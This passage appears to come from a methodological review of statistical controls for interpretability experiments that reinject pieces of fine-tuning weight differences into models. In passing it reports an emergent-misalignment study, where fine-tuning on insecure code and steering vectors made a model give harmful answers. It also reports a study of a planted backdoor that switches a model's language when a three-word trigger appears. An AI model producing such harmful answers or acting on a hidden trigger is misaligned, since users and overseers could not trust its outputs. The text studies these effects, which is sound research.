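The other controls follow the same logic. Randomising the direction on one side of the piece leaves a reading of about s/√d, and randomising both sides leaves s/d. For d = 1,000:

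| Control | Typical reading | Share of the piece's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The piece itself | s | 100% |
| Column permutation, row permutation, or rotation of one side | s/√d | 3.2% |
| Entry shuffle or Gaussian noise | s/d | 0.1% |
| Random rank-one piece of the same size | s/d | 0.1% |

The result of swapping between layers depends on how similar the two layers' directions are, so no single value holds in general. The last row of the table shows that matching the singular values does not by itself make a control demanding. A random rank-one piece has exactly the same singular values as the original piece, but its typical reading is as small as that of Gaussian noise because it keeps neither of the original's directions.

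Beating an entry shuffle is therefore weak evidence that a piece carries the specific behaviour. Along its own directions, the rank-one piece is about 1,000 times as strong as a typical shuffled copy. Even a full-rank piece of size s with 1,000 equally strong components has a reading of s/√1,000 along each of them, about 32 times the shuffled value. If shuffled copies leave the stripped model's score unchanged, beating them shows little more than that the piece raised the score. A piece that made every answer longer could pass if the behaviour score rewarded length.

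An entry shuffle can still rule out the explanation that any disturbance improves the stripped model, as it did for the earlier model that always answered "yes". For an input in a random direction, the piece and all the controls in the table produce outputs of the same average squared size, s²/d per unit of squared input, so if any disturbance helps, the shuffled copies will help too.

Column-permuted copies are harder to beat because they keep the piece's output direction. But the estimate of 3.2 percent assumes that the entries of v average zero. The average reading after a permutation is s times (the sum of v)²/d. If half of v's squared length comes from a constant that all its entries share, column-permuted copies keep half of the piece's effect on average. Randomly rotated copies lack this advantage because rotation does not preserve the constant. If a piece beats rotated copies but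 not column-permuted ones, the experimenter should check whether the piece mainly responds to the total of its inputs.

### Matching how much the model uses a direction

A piece's effect depends on the activations that reach it as well as on its size, rank and singular values. For an activation vector x, the rank-one piece adds s(v·x) in the direction u. If x has length 1 and its component along v is 0.3, the piece adds a signal of size 0.3s. The component of x along a random direction in 1,000 dimensions is typically only about 0.03, so a control with that input direction adds about 0.03s. The piece is then ten times as active as its control, although both have the same norm and rank. Another direction that the model uses as heavily as v might have the same effect on behaviour.

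The emergent misalignment study by Nadaf has this weakness. Removing the chosen subspace of activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of broadly harmful answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of equal rank at the same layers reduced it only to 27.5 percent, which is 0.7 percent of the chosen subspace's effect, the ratio given earlier. But a random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream contains on average only 4/5,120, or 0.08 percent, of a vector's squared length, and the chosen subspace contained much more. Nadaf acknowledges that the control cannot separate the effect of removing these particular directions from the effect of removing any directions that the model uses heavily, and did not run a control matched for use. The study also tested only one random subspace.

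The reverse experiment avoids part of this problem. Nadaf added vectors of fixed length to the activations of a model without the harmful training. At the highest dose that left the model's answers coherent, the chosen direction produced harmful answers 45.4 percent of the time, and a random direction of equal length produced none. The experimenter sets the length, so the control vector cannot be smaller just because the model rarely uses its direction. Later layers may still respond more strongly to directions they normally use.

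Random controls sometimes have a larger effect. In another experiment, Nadaf blocked fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions that harmful fine-tunes had used. This lowered the model's preference for harmful answers by 0.541 on a log-probability scale. Blocking eight random directions lowered it by 0.149, more than a quarter as much. The effect of blocking the chosen directions was borderline when Nadaf grouped related prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence that they matter more than random ones.

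A control matched for use could read along random directions that have similar activity on ordinary prompts. Or the experimenter could enlarge each shuffled copy until its average output equals the piece's. In the example above, the copy would have to be ten times as large, so its Frobenius norm would no longer match. Because one control cannot match everything, running both versions shows whether the result depends on this choice.

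The amount of change also matters when experimenters compare different parts of a model. In the medical fine-tune that *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) audited, the MLP matrices held 87.4 percent of the parameters examined and 87.8 percent of the change. Restoring them would bring back most of the change, so a high score would not show that MLPs matter more than an equal amount of change elsewhere. The paper therefore compares parts of the model with random selections containing a matched amount of change.

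### Controls that change two things at once

A control that destroys two properties is hard to interpret, because either loss could explain the result. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in research on connectomes, which are maps of a brain's connections. To test whether the brain's wiring was special, earlier researchers had used a human connectome as a fixed artificial network, trained only a final layer on top, and compared its performance with that of randomly rewired copies. But the rewiring changed which regions were connected and also reassigned the connection strengths.

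Bertamini and colleagues separated the two effects with an intermediate network that keeps the real wiring but assigns the strengths by the control's own rule. The total difference is then a sum:

real − rewired = (real wiring with reassigned strengths − rewired) + (real − real wiring with reassigned strengths).

The first bracket measures the wiring and the second measures the placement of the strengths. Each term is an average over many random assignments, divided by the standard deviation of the rewired copies' scores.

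On a memory test, five adult connectomes scored on average 2.76 standard deviations below their rewired copies. This apparent deficit came from where the weights were placed rather than from the wiring, since the difference became +0.30 when the same rule assigned the weights on both sides. The paper draws no conclusion from this test alone, because the test's scoring method makes the values less trustworthy than those of the main task. On the main task, the same correction reduced the average advantage of 200 adult connectomes from 0.98 to 0.70 standard deviations, so weight placement accounted for 28 percent of it. With two other rewiring methods, it accounted for 56 and 75 percent.

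The same decomposition works for a sparse piece of a network, such as the class circuits that Zhang restored in a pruned image classifier. Shuffling entries across whole matrices would change both which connections are restored and what values they have. Suppose a circuit restores 0.80 of the lost performance, but only 0.30 when its values are shuffled among its own connections, and 0.05 when the same values are placed on randomly chosen connections. Of the total advantage of 0.75, 0.25 then comes from the choice of connections and 0.50 from the arrangement of the values.

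Random rewiring can also introduce features that the original lacks. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) examined a control that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. In the rewired network, 10.6 percent of the output weight from smell receptors went directly to descending neurons, which lead towards the motor system. To test whether these shortcuts mattered, the paper added them to the real connectome until they carried the same share of the weight, and removed them from the rewired one. It also built controls that left the sensory and motor connections untouched while replacing about nine in ten of the others. Shuffling a sparse piece across a whole matrix also creates new connections, and keeping the zeros in place avoids this.

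It also helps to measure what a control actually preserves. Bertamini and colleagues tested a rewiring method meant to keep each brain region's total connection strength. The totals in the rewired networks correlated with the real ones at only 0.88, compared with 0.9998 for a slower method.

### Scrambling the labels instead of the weights

All the controls in the first table start from a finished piece. But the procedure that produced the piece may favour directions with large effects, whatever behaviour it was supposed to find. To test this, an experimenter can repeat the procedure after removing the information that defines the behaviour.

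In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) compared this kind of control with a geometric one in a study of activations. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a wrong option. This cue often changed their answers, which they then had to explain. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the residual stream that encoded which option the cue named, then erased it to see whether the start of the explanation changed.

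Eftekharizadeh used two controls. The covariance-matched control was a random direction drawn to match how the activations usually vary, so it tended to lie where the model was active. It tests whether any direction with typical activity would have the same effect. For the shuffled-label control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the record of which options the cues had named, then fitted a direction to the same activations with the same method. This control tests whether the fitting method would produce an equally effective direction without correct information about the cue.

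On Llama-3.2-3B, the direction explained about 95 percent of the variation in the cue on held-out questions. Erasing it moved the model's predictions only 0.28 percent as much as changing the cue did. This effect was clearly larger than that of the covariance-matched control in all three repetitions, but the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it. An experimenter who had used only the covariance-matched control would have concluded that the effect depended on the cue.

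Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations, because erasing directions of equal length can remove very different amounts. Erasing the shuffled-label direction made changes 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing the real one, which made that comparison fair. The covariance-matched control made changes about 1.9 times as large and still had less effect. However, scrambling the labels changed not only the cue's identity but also which pairs of options appeared together in the fitting data.

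The study's one positive result was on Llama-3.2-1B, where replacing the activation along the cue direction with its value under a different cue had a greater effect than both controls. But the real replacement was about three times as large as the shuffled-label one and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched one, so the size of the edit could explain the difference in effect.

When the part being tested is a piece of the weight difference produced by fine-tuning, the equivalent control comes from a second fine-tune on the same examples, with the answers assigned to the wrong questions. The experimenter takes the same piece of the new weight difference, rescales it to the norm of the original piece and adds it to the same stripped model. This requires another training run, but it preserves much of what fine-tuning does to the weights regardless of the behaviour, including changes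 that may restore general function.

A measurement by Nadaf shows how much a result in weight space can depend on the control. Nadaf calculated how closely the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code pointed towards weights that favour harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.0194. A random direction in the weights scored 0.0000029, so the insecure code appeared to be nearly 7,000 times as effective. But the first step on the same code with its answers matched to the wrong prompts scored higher, at 0.0317, as did a step on harmless chat, at 0.0235. The comparison that isolated harmful intent used the same code presented as educational material. That scored 0.0179, a small but consistent difference from the insecure code.

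## How far above the control is far enough?

A useless piece can score above its shuffled copies by luck, and a useful piece can fail to. The risk of either mistake depends on how many copies, prompts and training runs the experimenter used, and on how many pieces they tried.

### The permutation p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the piece's numbers are in no better an order than a random one. The piece and its m shuffled copies are then m + 1 random arrangements of the same numbers, and each has the same chance of restoring the most. If b copies restore at least as much as the piece, the p-value is

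p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

With five copies, p cannot fall below 1/6, because a useless piece outscores all five by chance one time in six. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 copies. With 99 copies, a piece can still pass if up to four of them match or outscore it.

The 1 in the numerator counts the piece itself as one of the arrangements. Many researchers leave it out and report b/m. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this usually produces too many false positives. If the null hypothesis is true, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 20 copies, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time. The error matters most when b is 0. For example, if a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero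 even if no gene has any effect. No correction for the number of tests removes them, because any multiple of zero is zero.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula with the added ones is exact, including that the permutations all differ in effect from each other and from the original order. Experimenters usually draw each shuffle independently, so repeats can occur, and the formula then gives a p-value slightly higher than the exact one. This hardly matters for a matrix with a million different entries, but it could matter when the experimenter shuffles a piece's six nonzero entries among their own positions, because there are only 720 possible orders.

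A piece can have a small p-value and still restore little of the behaviour. Copies with fully shuffled entries often leave the stripped model almost unchanged, so their scores lie close together and a piece can outscore them all with a tiny gain. Suppose the stripped model scores 30, the intact model scores 80, and 999 copies all score between 29.5 and 30.5. A piece that scores 31 has a p-value of 0.001 but a restoration of only 0.02. The experimenter therefore needs a minimum restoration as well as a p-value threshold, and should choose both before running the test. The minimum depends on how the experimenter will use the result, so it cannot be calculated from the scores alone.

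### Testing many pieces

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates this error with BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. It tested whether the model's activations correlated with whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Several combinations of layer and direction passed the 0.05 significance threshold, although random weights contain no learned information about sentiment.

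According to the paper, a standard correction for the number of tests should remove these results. It describes harder cases, in which an effect is well above chance but also appears in a randomised network. The correction does not help there, because chance was the wrong comparison.

If an experimenter tests 200 useless pieces at a threshold of 0.05, about ten will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 and keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below 5 percent. Since p cannot be lower than 1/(1 + m) with m copies, each piece needs at least 3,999 copies, and with exactly that many it has to beat them all.

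The experimenter can avoid most of this work by stopping early. A single copy that matches the piece raises its final p-value to at least 2/4,000, or 0.0005, so the piece has already failed. A useless piece beats its first j copies with probability 1/(j + 1). The average number of copies it needs before it fails or reaches the limit is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/3,999 ≈ 9.

The verdicts are exactly the same as in the full test, and only pieces that pass need all 3,999 copies.

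Another method uses the maximum statistic. In each round, the experimenter makes a shuffled copy of each of the 200 pieces, reinjects the copies one at a time and records only the highest restoration. A piece that beats the maxima of 99 rounds has a p-value of 0.01, which is already corrected for testing 200 pieces because each maximum is taken over 200 copies. If the scores of some pieces' copies vary much more than the rest, those copies will set nearly every maximum. The experimenter can prevent this by measuring each score in standard deviations from the average for that piece's copies.

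Bonferroni and the maximum statistic both limit the chance of even one false pass. An experimenter who can accept a few may prefer to control the false discovery rate. In the notation of *Finite-Sample FDR Control for Greedy Aggregation over Networks* (2026), this rate is the average value of V/R, where R is the number of hypotheses that a procedure declares real and V is the number of those that are false. The ratio counts as zero when R is zero.

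The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For 200 pieces and a rate of 5 percent, it finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/200, and passes the first k pieces. If 20 pieces each beat all 199 of their copies, their p-values are 0.005, which exactly meets the limit for k = 20. But if only one piece carries the behaviour, it has to meet the limit for k = 1, which is the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025.

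The experimenter could also screen all 200 pieces quickly and run the full test on the best ten, using new prompts. The correction should still cover all 200 pieces, even though correcting for only ten tests would require just 199 copies per piece. New prompts remove luck that came from the old prompts, but a useless piece may also have a lucky arrangement of numbers, which stays the same on every prompt.

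Suppose all 200 pieces are useless, their copies have similar scores, and the screen correctly finds the best piece. The 200 pieces and the 199 copies used to test the best one make 399 random arrangements. The probability that the best of these is an original piece is 200/399, so a useless piece passes about half the time. Correcting for all 200 pieces avoids this error and still saves most of the work.

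| Method | Reinjections for 200 pieces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni in full | 799,800 | Very expensive |
| Bonferroni, stopping at the first match | About 9 per useless piece, 3,999 per piece that passes | No precise p-values for pieces that fail |
| Maximum statistic, 99 rounds | 19,800 | Scores must be comparable between pieces |
| False discovery rate, 199 copies each | 39,800 | Cannot pass fewer than 20 pieces |
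| Screening to ten, then Bonferroni for 200 | About 40,200 | Misses useful pieces that rank low in the screen |

These counts exclude the single reinjection that each original piece needs.

### Prompts, answers and training runs

A permutation p-value applies to the prompts in the test. Whether the result would hold for other prompts depends on how many there were. If a model gets a fraction q of n prompts right, the standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(q(1 − q)/n). For 200 prompts and an accuracy near 50 percent, this is

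√(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 points. Reducing it to one point would take 2,500 prompts.

Scoring the piece and its copies on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because a hard prompt is usually hard for both. Suppose a piece and one copy are scored on the same 200 prompts, and on 10 percent of them one is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then at most √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points, compared with 5 points if each were scored on its own 200 prompts.

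Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Repeating each prompt reduces this source of error, but not the error from testing a limited number of prompts. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of success on half of the 200 prompts and an 80 percent chance on the other half. Asking each prompt ten times lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 2.3 points, and no number of repeats can bring it below 2.1. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would wrongly give 1.1 points.

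Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent.

Training runs are the next level up. If the claim concerns one particular model, one run is enough. If it concerns what fine-tuning on certain data does to a model, the training run is the unit that counts, and more prompts cannot replace more runs. Suppose a piece's gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the experimenter scores each of five runs on its own 200 prompts with a standard error of 3.5 points. The average gain has a standard error of

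√((10² + 3.5²)/5) = 4.7 points.

Using 20,000 prompts per run lowers this only to 4.5 points. Using 20 runs with 200 prompts each lowers it to 2.4.

Even separate training runs may not be independent. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers in pairs. The two runs in a pair used the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order, but differed in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Truong counted each pair as one unit, so 20 runs gave ten units.

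With very few runs, some tests cannot give a small p-value. A sign test, for example, counts only how often one method beats another. *Wiring Beats Blending*, which compares ways to initialise a model, notes that three wins in three runs give a two-sided p-value of 0.25, and six wins in six runs give 0.031.

Researchers may also overlook random choices in an experiment that affect its results. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patched activations from donor prompts into a model's runs on other prompts. A random seed determined which donor went with which prompt. In a task about tracking objects as they changed places, Mazaheri tested 42 components under four pairings, controlling the false discovery rate at 5 percent each time. The pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, and only 14 were significant in all four.

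Using a single pairing would therefore have identified 7 to 64 percent more components than were stable. Ten of the 12 unstable components were individual attention heads with very small effects, while the results for whole attention blocks and the residual stream were stable. Correcting for multiple tests could not prevent this, because the correction assumed a fixed pairing. Reinjection uses no donors, but an experimenter can repeat it with a different random selection of prompts to see which pieces still pass.

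### Choosing and measuring on the same prompts

Circular analysis means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. A treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so researchers divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some of those neurons were quiet at first only by chance, and would have returned to their usual activity without treatment.

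An earlier section showed that a useless piece can pass if the experimenter selects it for its high score on the test prompts. This circular analysis also exaggerates the effect of pieces that do work. Suppose ten pieces each add 5 points to the stripped model's score, and chance moves each measurement independently by about 3.5 points. The highest-scoring piece will appear to add about 10 points, but on new prompts it will add about 5.

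The control has to go through the same selection as the piece. Mazaheri trained a classifier to identify which of 20 languages a passage was in from a model's activations, and chose the layer by a fixed rule. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, but when Mazaheri shuffled the language labels and repeated the procedure, including the choice of layer, accuracy reached 9 percent. So 9 percent was the fair baseline for the real classifier, which scored between 57.5 and 80.8 percent depending on the task. An experimenter who searches a weight residual for the best piece can do the same by shuffling every piece, repeating the search and recording the score of the best shuffled piece.

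Choices other than the piece can also make a test circular. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* mentions an early study that openly reported choosing its time windows after inspecting the recordings. More often, researchers alternate between looking at the data and testing it for months, until they lose track of which came first. In reinjection, it is similarly tempting to choose the behaviour score, the range of layers and the way of dividing the residual after looking at the data.

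Besides using different prompts to choose a piece and to test it, the experimenter should fix the list of tests in advance. *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) split brain scans from 94 people into 47 for discovery and 47 for checking the results. A standard map of the brain determined the 67,969 locations to test, so no location could be added or dropped because of its result. An experimenter studying a weight residual can do the same by listing all the pieces before scoring any.

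Splitting the data does not help if the researcher has already used all of it to design the analysis. Truong developed the method on five pairs of runs, then trained ten new pairs to confirm the main measurement. A later finding came from all 15 pairs. The analysis predicted each pair from the others, but Truong still describes the finding as unconfirmed because Truong had used some of the same data to choose what to measure.

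### When the gap is small

As noted earlier, restoration means little when the gap between the stripped and intact models is small. If the errors in the gain and the gap are independent, the standard error of a restoration r is roughly

√(s_gain² + r² × s_gap²) / gap.

Suppose the gain and the gap each have a standard error of 3 points. A gain of 25 points out of a gap of 50 gives a restoration of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.07. A gain of 3 points out of a gap of 6 also gives 0.50, but with a standard error of 0.56. Even 0.56 understates the uncertainty, because the true gap could be close to zero, where the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

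Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, avoided such a ratio by reporting absolute units. They studied a model whose developers had planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when it reads three Latin words (nine tokens). They scored the behaviour as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The score was typically 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after they replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, a gap of 6.4. They then restored parts of the activations and calculated the percentage of the gap that each part recovered.

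As a control, Kulumba and colleagues put the nine tokens in random order, which usually failed to trigger the switch. The scores with and without noise then differed by only about 0.25. A random change of 0.25 is 4 percent of the gap for the real trigger but 100 percent for the scrambled one, so they plotted the scrambled controls in logits and kept percentages for the main results.

The same problem can arise in a reinjection test when an experimenter calculates restoration separately for each training run and then averages the results. Suppose three runs have gaps of 50, 50 and 2 points, and reinjecting the piece gains 25, 25 and 3 points. The restorations are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The third run, which has hardly any gap, raises the average from 0.5 to 0.83. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.52.

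The denominator also depends on how the experimenter damages the model. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with common English words instead of noise, the damaged score fell from −0.9 to −2.4 and the gap widened to 7.9. A gain of 4 logits would be 63 percent of the gap with noise and 51 percent of the gap with words. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at later layers, but at layer 3, restoring the residual stream at the final token recovered 1 percent with noise and 47 percent with words. The change in the gap is too small to explain that difference. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise, which also disrupted what later attention heads read from the other trigger positions. Reinjecting a piece could fail for a similar reason if stripping has damaged the parts of the model that the piece depends on.

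### What a failed test means

If a piece does no better than its shuffled copies, it may not carry the behaviour, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. The piece may also work only in combination with others, which collecting more data would not reveal.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Suppose a piece truly scores 5 points more than its average copy, and the standard error of the difference is 3 points. At a threshold of 0.05, the measured difference has to exceed about 4.9 points, so the test misses the piece about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes a little more than twice as many prompts. With the original number of prompts and the Bonferroni threshold for 200 pieces, the test would detect it only about 4 percent of the time. With five shuffled copies, a permutation test has no power at a threshold of 0.05.

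Before claiming that a piece has no important effect, the experimenter has to choose an equivalence margin, which is the smallest effect that would be important. If the gap is 50 points and a restoration of 0.10 would matter, the margin is 5 points. Suppose a piece beats its average copy by 1 point, with a standard error of 3. The upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval is 5.9 points, which is above the margin, so an important effect remains possible. With four times as many prompts, the standard error would be 1.5 and the upper limit 3.5. The experimenter could then conclude that any advantage over the copies is probably too small to matter.

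Truong tested whether 15 measurements of a partly trained network could identify a network from another run that would react similarly to a change in training. Adding them to simpler measurements, such as loss and weight norm, improved the matches by 16.1 percent. Truong then made placebos by keeping the part of each measurement that the simpler ones could predict and shuffling the rest between runs. Thirty percent of the placebos did at least as well, so the improvement was not evidence that the 15 measurements helped. Another way to check the strength of a test is to plant a signal of known size, called a positive control.

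Truong then altered the 15 measurements so that they carried known amounts of information about the networks' reactions, and repeated the test. It reliably detected the added signal only at a strength of 0.710 or more. The real measurements had a signal of 0.092 on the same scale. The result is evidence against a strong signal of the kind Truong added, but the test would probably have missed a real signal as weak as 0.092. Truong makes no claim about signals below the threshold.

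An experimenter could measure the sensitivity of a reinjection test by fine-tuning a single matrix to produce the behaviour, so that the behaviour's location is known. They could then scale the change down until the matrix no longer passes the test. The smallest change that still passes is the test's detection limit for that number of prompts and copies.

Even a sensitive test can give a misleading negative result if it measures the wrong property. *Wiring Beats Blending* ran four tests comparing the residual from its linear prediction of a smaller model's weights with shuffled or random versions, and three found no difference. The residuals of different layers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.0002, no more than after shuffling, and the predictors described earlier failed on new layers and on another pair of models. The p-values for the predictors were 0.99 or higher, but the extremely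 narrow interval for the difference between real and shuffled data is stronger evidence.

In the fourth test, the residual did differ from the shuffled versions. Its effective rank, which measures how evenly its strength is spread across its singular components, was 2.8 to 6.4 percent lower. The paper describes this as a faint statistical trace that no predictor could use.

None of these tests measured behaviour, but a separate check shows how much the residual matters. When the predicted matrices replaced the real ones, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 35,212. Adding the predictors' learned correction reduced it only to 34,373. Adding the residual itself must recreate the original model, whose perplexity is 15.6.

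## Is it this behaviour that comes back, or general function?

A model with a perplexity of 35,212 can hardly write a sentence, so it fails at arithmetic, translation and everything else. A piece that made the model fluent again would raise its arithmetic score even if the piece had nothing to do with arithmetic. Shuffled copies of the piece would not make the model fluent, so the piece would pass the reinjection test.

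The scale of the activations can cause the same problem. Suppose stripping cuts a signal that an early layer sends to all later layers from 10 to 5. A piece that adds the missing 5 helps every task that depends on those layers. Copies of the piece with shuffled entries add almost nothing to that signal, so the piece outperforms them on whichever task the experimenter measures.

### Measuring specificity

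Specificity is the amount by which a piece restores the target behaviour more than it restores unrelated ones. Random changes may help one task more than another, so each restoration needs its own control. On every task, the experimenter subtracts the average restoration of the shuffled copies from the restoration of the piece, which gives the piece's advantage. Then

specificity = advantage on the target − average advantage on unrelated tasks.

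Suppose the intact model scores 80 on both arithmetic and reading comprehension, and the stripped model scores 30 on arithmetic and 40 on reading. The table shows each score with its restoration in brackets.

| | Arithmetic, piece | Arithmetic, copies | Reading, piece | Reading, copies | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General piece | 55 (0.50) | 32 (0.04) | 60 (0.50) | 42 (0.05) | 0.46 − 0.45 = 0.01 |
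| Specific piece | 52 (0.44) | 32 (0.04) | 44 (0.10) | 42 (0.05) | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 |

The general piece brings back about half of both arithmetic and reading ability, so calling it an arithmetic piece would be a mistake. The reading scores are needed to see this, because the general piece looks slightly better on arithmetic alone.

Specificity is less certain than either restoration because it combines the errors of both. If each advantage has an independent standard error of 0.07, their difference has a standard error of about 0.10. A specificity of 0.35 would then be clearly above zero, but 0.15 would not. If stripping did not damage an unrelated task, the experimenter can only check that the piece does not change the task's score, measured in points.

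Tasks also differ in how much general function they need. A half-repaired model might answer most multiple-choice questions but still fail at long calculations. If the target is the easier task, a piece that repairs general function will look specific to it. A second piece with the opposite pattern is good evidence against this explanation, because a difference in difficulty cannot explain why one piece restores arithmetic but not reading while another does the reverse. The class circuits that Zhang restored in a pruned image classifier show a weaker version of this pattern. A class's own circuit helped it most, but other classes' circuits also helped.

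### Separating maths from language

Deleting weights raises the same question as restoring them. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for weights specific to maths in five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each weight with the Wanda measure from the pruning experiment, once on maths problems and once on other questions. Setting the top-scoring weights for maths to zero destroyed the models' performance on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, along with their reading comprehension and general knowledge.

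The researchers then left in place any weight that also ranked highly on the other questions. Deleting the other selected weights still destroyed maths performance, so the researchers could not have distinguished the two selections using GSM8K scores alone. But the other scores fell only about as much as they did after deleting an equal number of random weights.

The filter protects whichever ability it uses as the comparison, so testing on an ability it did not use is fairer. Christ and colleagues did this by filtering with either reading or general-knowledge questions and testing on both. However, they tried eight selection sizes, from 0.01 to 15 percent of the weights, and reported the one that performed best, which probably makes the behaviour look more separate from general function than it is.

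They also enlarged the filtered weights by 1 or 10 percent, depending on the model, which improved GSM8K performance by 4 to 17 percent without harming the other scores. But enlarging random weights also improved GSM8K performance in some models, again without harming the other scores. A gain on the target task with no loss on others is therefore not enough to show that the weights are specific to that task. Enlarging random weights must also fail to improve the target.

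### When the score rises because an edit undoes harm

A model may have a skill but score badly because something interferes with it. Removing the interference raises the score without adding any skill, so an experimenter who sees only the higher score may wrongly conclude that the edit restored the skill.

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, created such interference on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 32,000 maths examples that each paired a question and its correct final answer with the worked reasoning for a different question. They used LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights fixed and learns a low-rank update (here rank 16) to add to them. They then replaced the update with various simplified versions. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs, each tested on 1,319 GSM8K problems.

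| Added to the base model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% |
| The full, damaging update | 23.8% |
| A random rank-one projection of the update | 80.1% |
| The leading singular component | 42.8% |
| The other 15 components | 30.9% |
| The full update, shrunk to the norm of the leading component | 23.9% |
| The leading component, stored at one bit per number | 83.2% |

Replacing the full update with a random rank-one projection raises accuracy by 56 points, but 54 of those points only return the model to the 77.6 percent it scores with no update. The projection usually discards most of a rank-16 update, which removes most of the damage the update did. The gain therefore doesn't show that one random direction holds most of the model's mathematical skill, which was in the base weights throughout.

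This is clearer in the restoration formula if we treat the base model as the stripped model and the damaged model as the intact one, so that the "behaviour" is the loss of 54 points. The leading component reproduces 65 percent of this loss, the other 15 together reproduce 87 percent, and the random projection reproduces −5 percent. This suggests that the leading component carries the damage, if it carries anything, but the conclusion is provisional because the random projection is probably much smaller and so is not a size-matched control.

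A weakened update can also beat the base model. David and colleagues explain this with an approximation. If an experimenter adds the update at strength α, the score is roughly

base score + gα − hα²/2,

where g measures how much a small dose helps and h how fast the harm grows. The score peaks at α = g/h, and every strength between 0 and 2g/h beats the base model. For example, the curve 78 + 44α − 98α² starts at 78, peaks at about 83 when α is 0.22 and falls to 24 at full strength.

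Much of the recovery in the experiment comes from shrinking the leading component. Rescaling that component at full precision recovered most of the accuracy that storing it at one bit recovered. Shrinking the full update to the norm of the leading component recovered none, though this may only be because the leading component accounts for most of the update's size.

The best compressed version scores 5.7 points above the base model, and only this part of its gain could come from something the update taught. Its score of 83.2 percent equals that of a similar update trained on correctly matched reasoning. The random projection also scored 2.5 points above the base model, so even the 5.7-point gain cannot clearly be attributed to one component. The researchers leave open whether errors from ordinary fine-tuning have the same structure as this deliberate corruption.

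An experimenter needs a third reference score, from a model with neither the piece nor the harm, to avoid mistaking the repair of general function for evidence that the piece carries the behaviour. Here that model is the base model. Without its score, the random projection would seem to carry the behaviour.

### Undoing equal amounts of a fine-tune

Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage abilities it was not meant to affect. *Spectral Unforgetting* fine-tuned two small language models on seven tasks each, then tested each fine-tuned model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points, 55 rose by at least that much, and 41 changed by less. In the worst case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions cut its GSM8K accuracy from 93.0 to 1.1 percent.

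The paper repairs this damage by deleting the smaller singular components of the fine-tuning difference, assuming that the large components contain what the task taught and the small ones are mostly noise from training. For a square matrix, it deletes every component whose singular value is below about 2.86 times the median. Deleting these components brought the medical model's GSM8K accuracy back to 81.6 percent. The method uses only the two sets of weights and no maths problems, so the recovery does not mean it found where arithmetic is located.

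The paper's "healed" score uses the restoration formula, with the fine-tuned model as the stripped model and the base model as the intact one, so a method that undid the whole fine-tune would recover every lost ability and score 100 percent. The paper therefore also measures what share of the accidental gains on other benchmarks survives, how many unchanged benchmarks stay unchanged, and how much accuracy remains on the trained task. A rival method that reverts 90 percent of the changed entries healed 86.9 percent of the damage, the most of the seven methods compared, but left the improved benchmarks slightly below their original level. Deleting small components healed 80.9 percent of the damage and preserved 73.1 percent of the gains.

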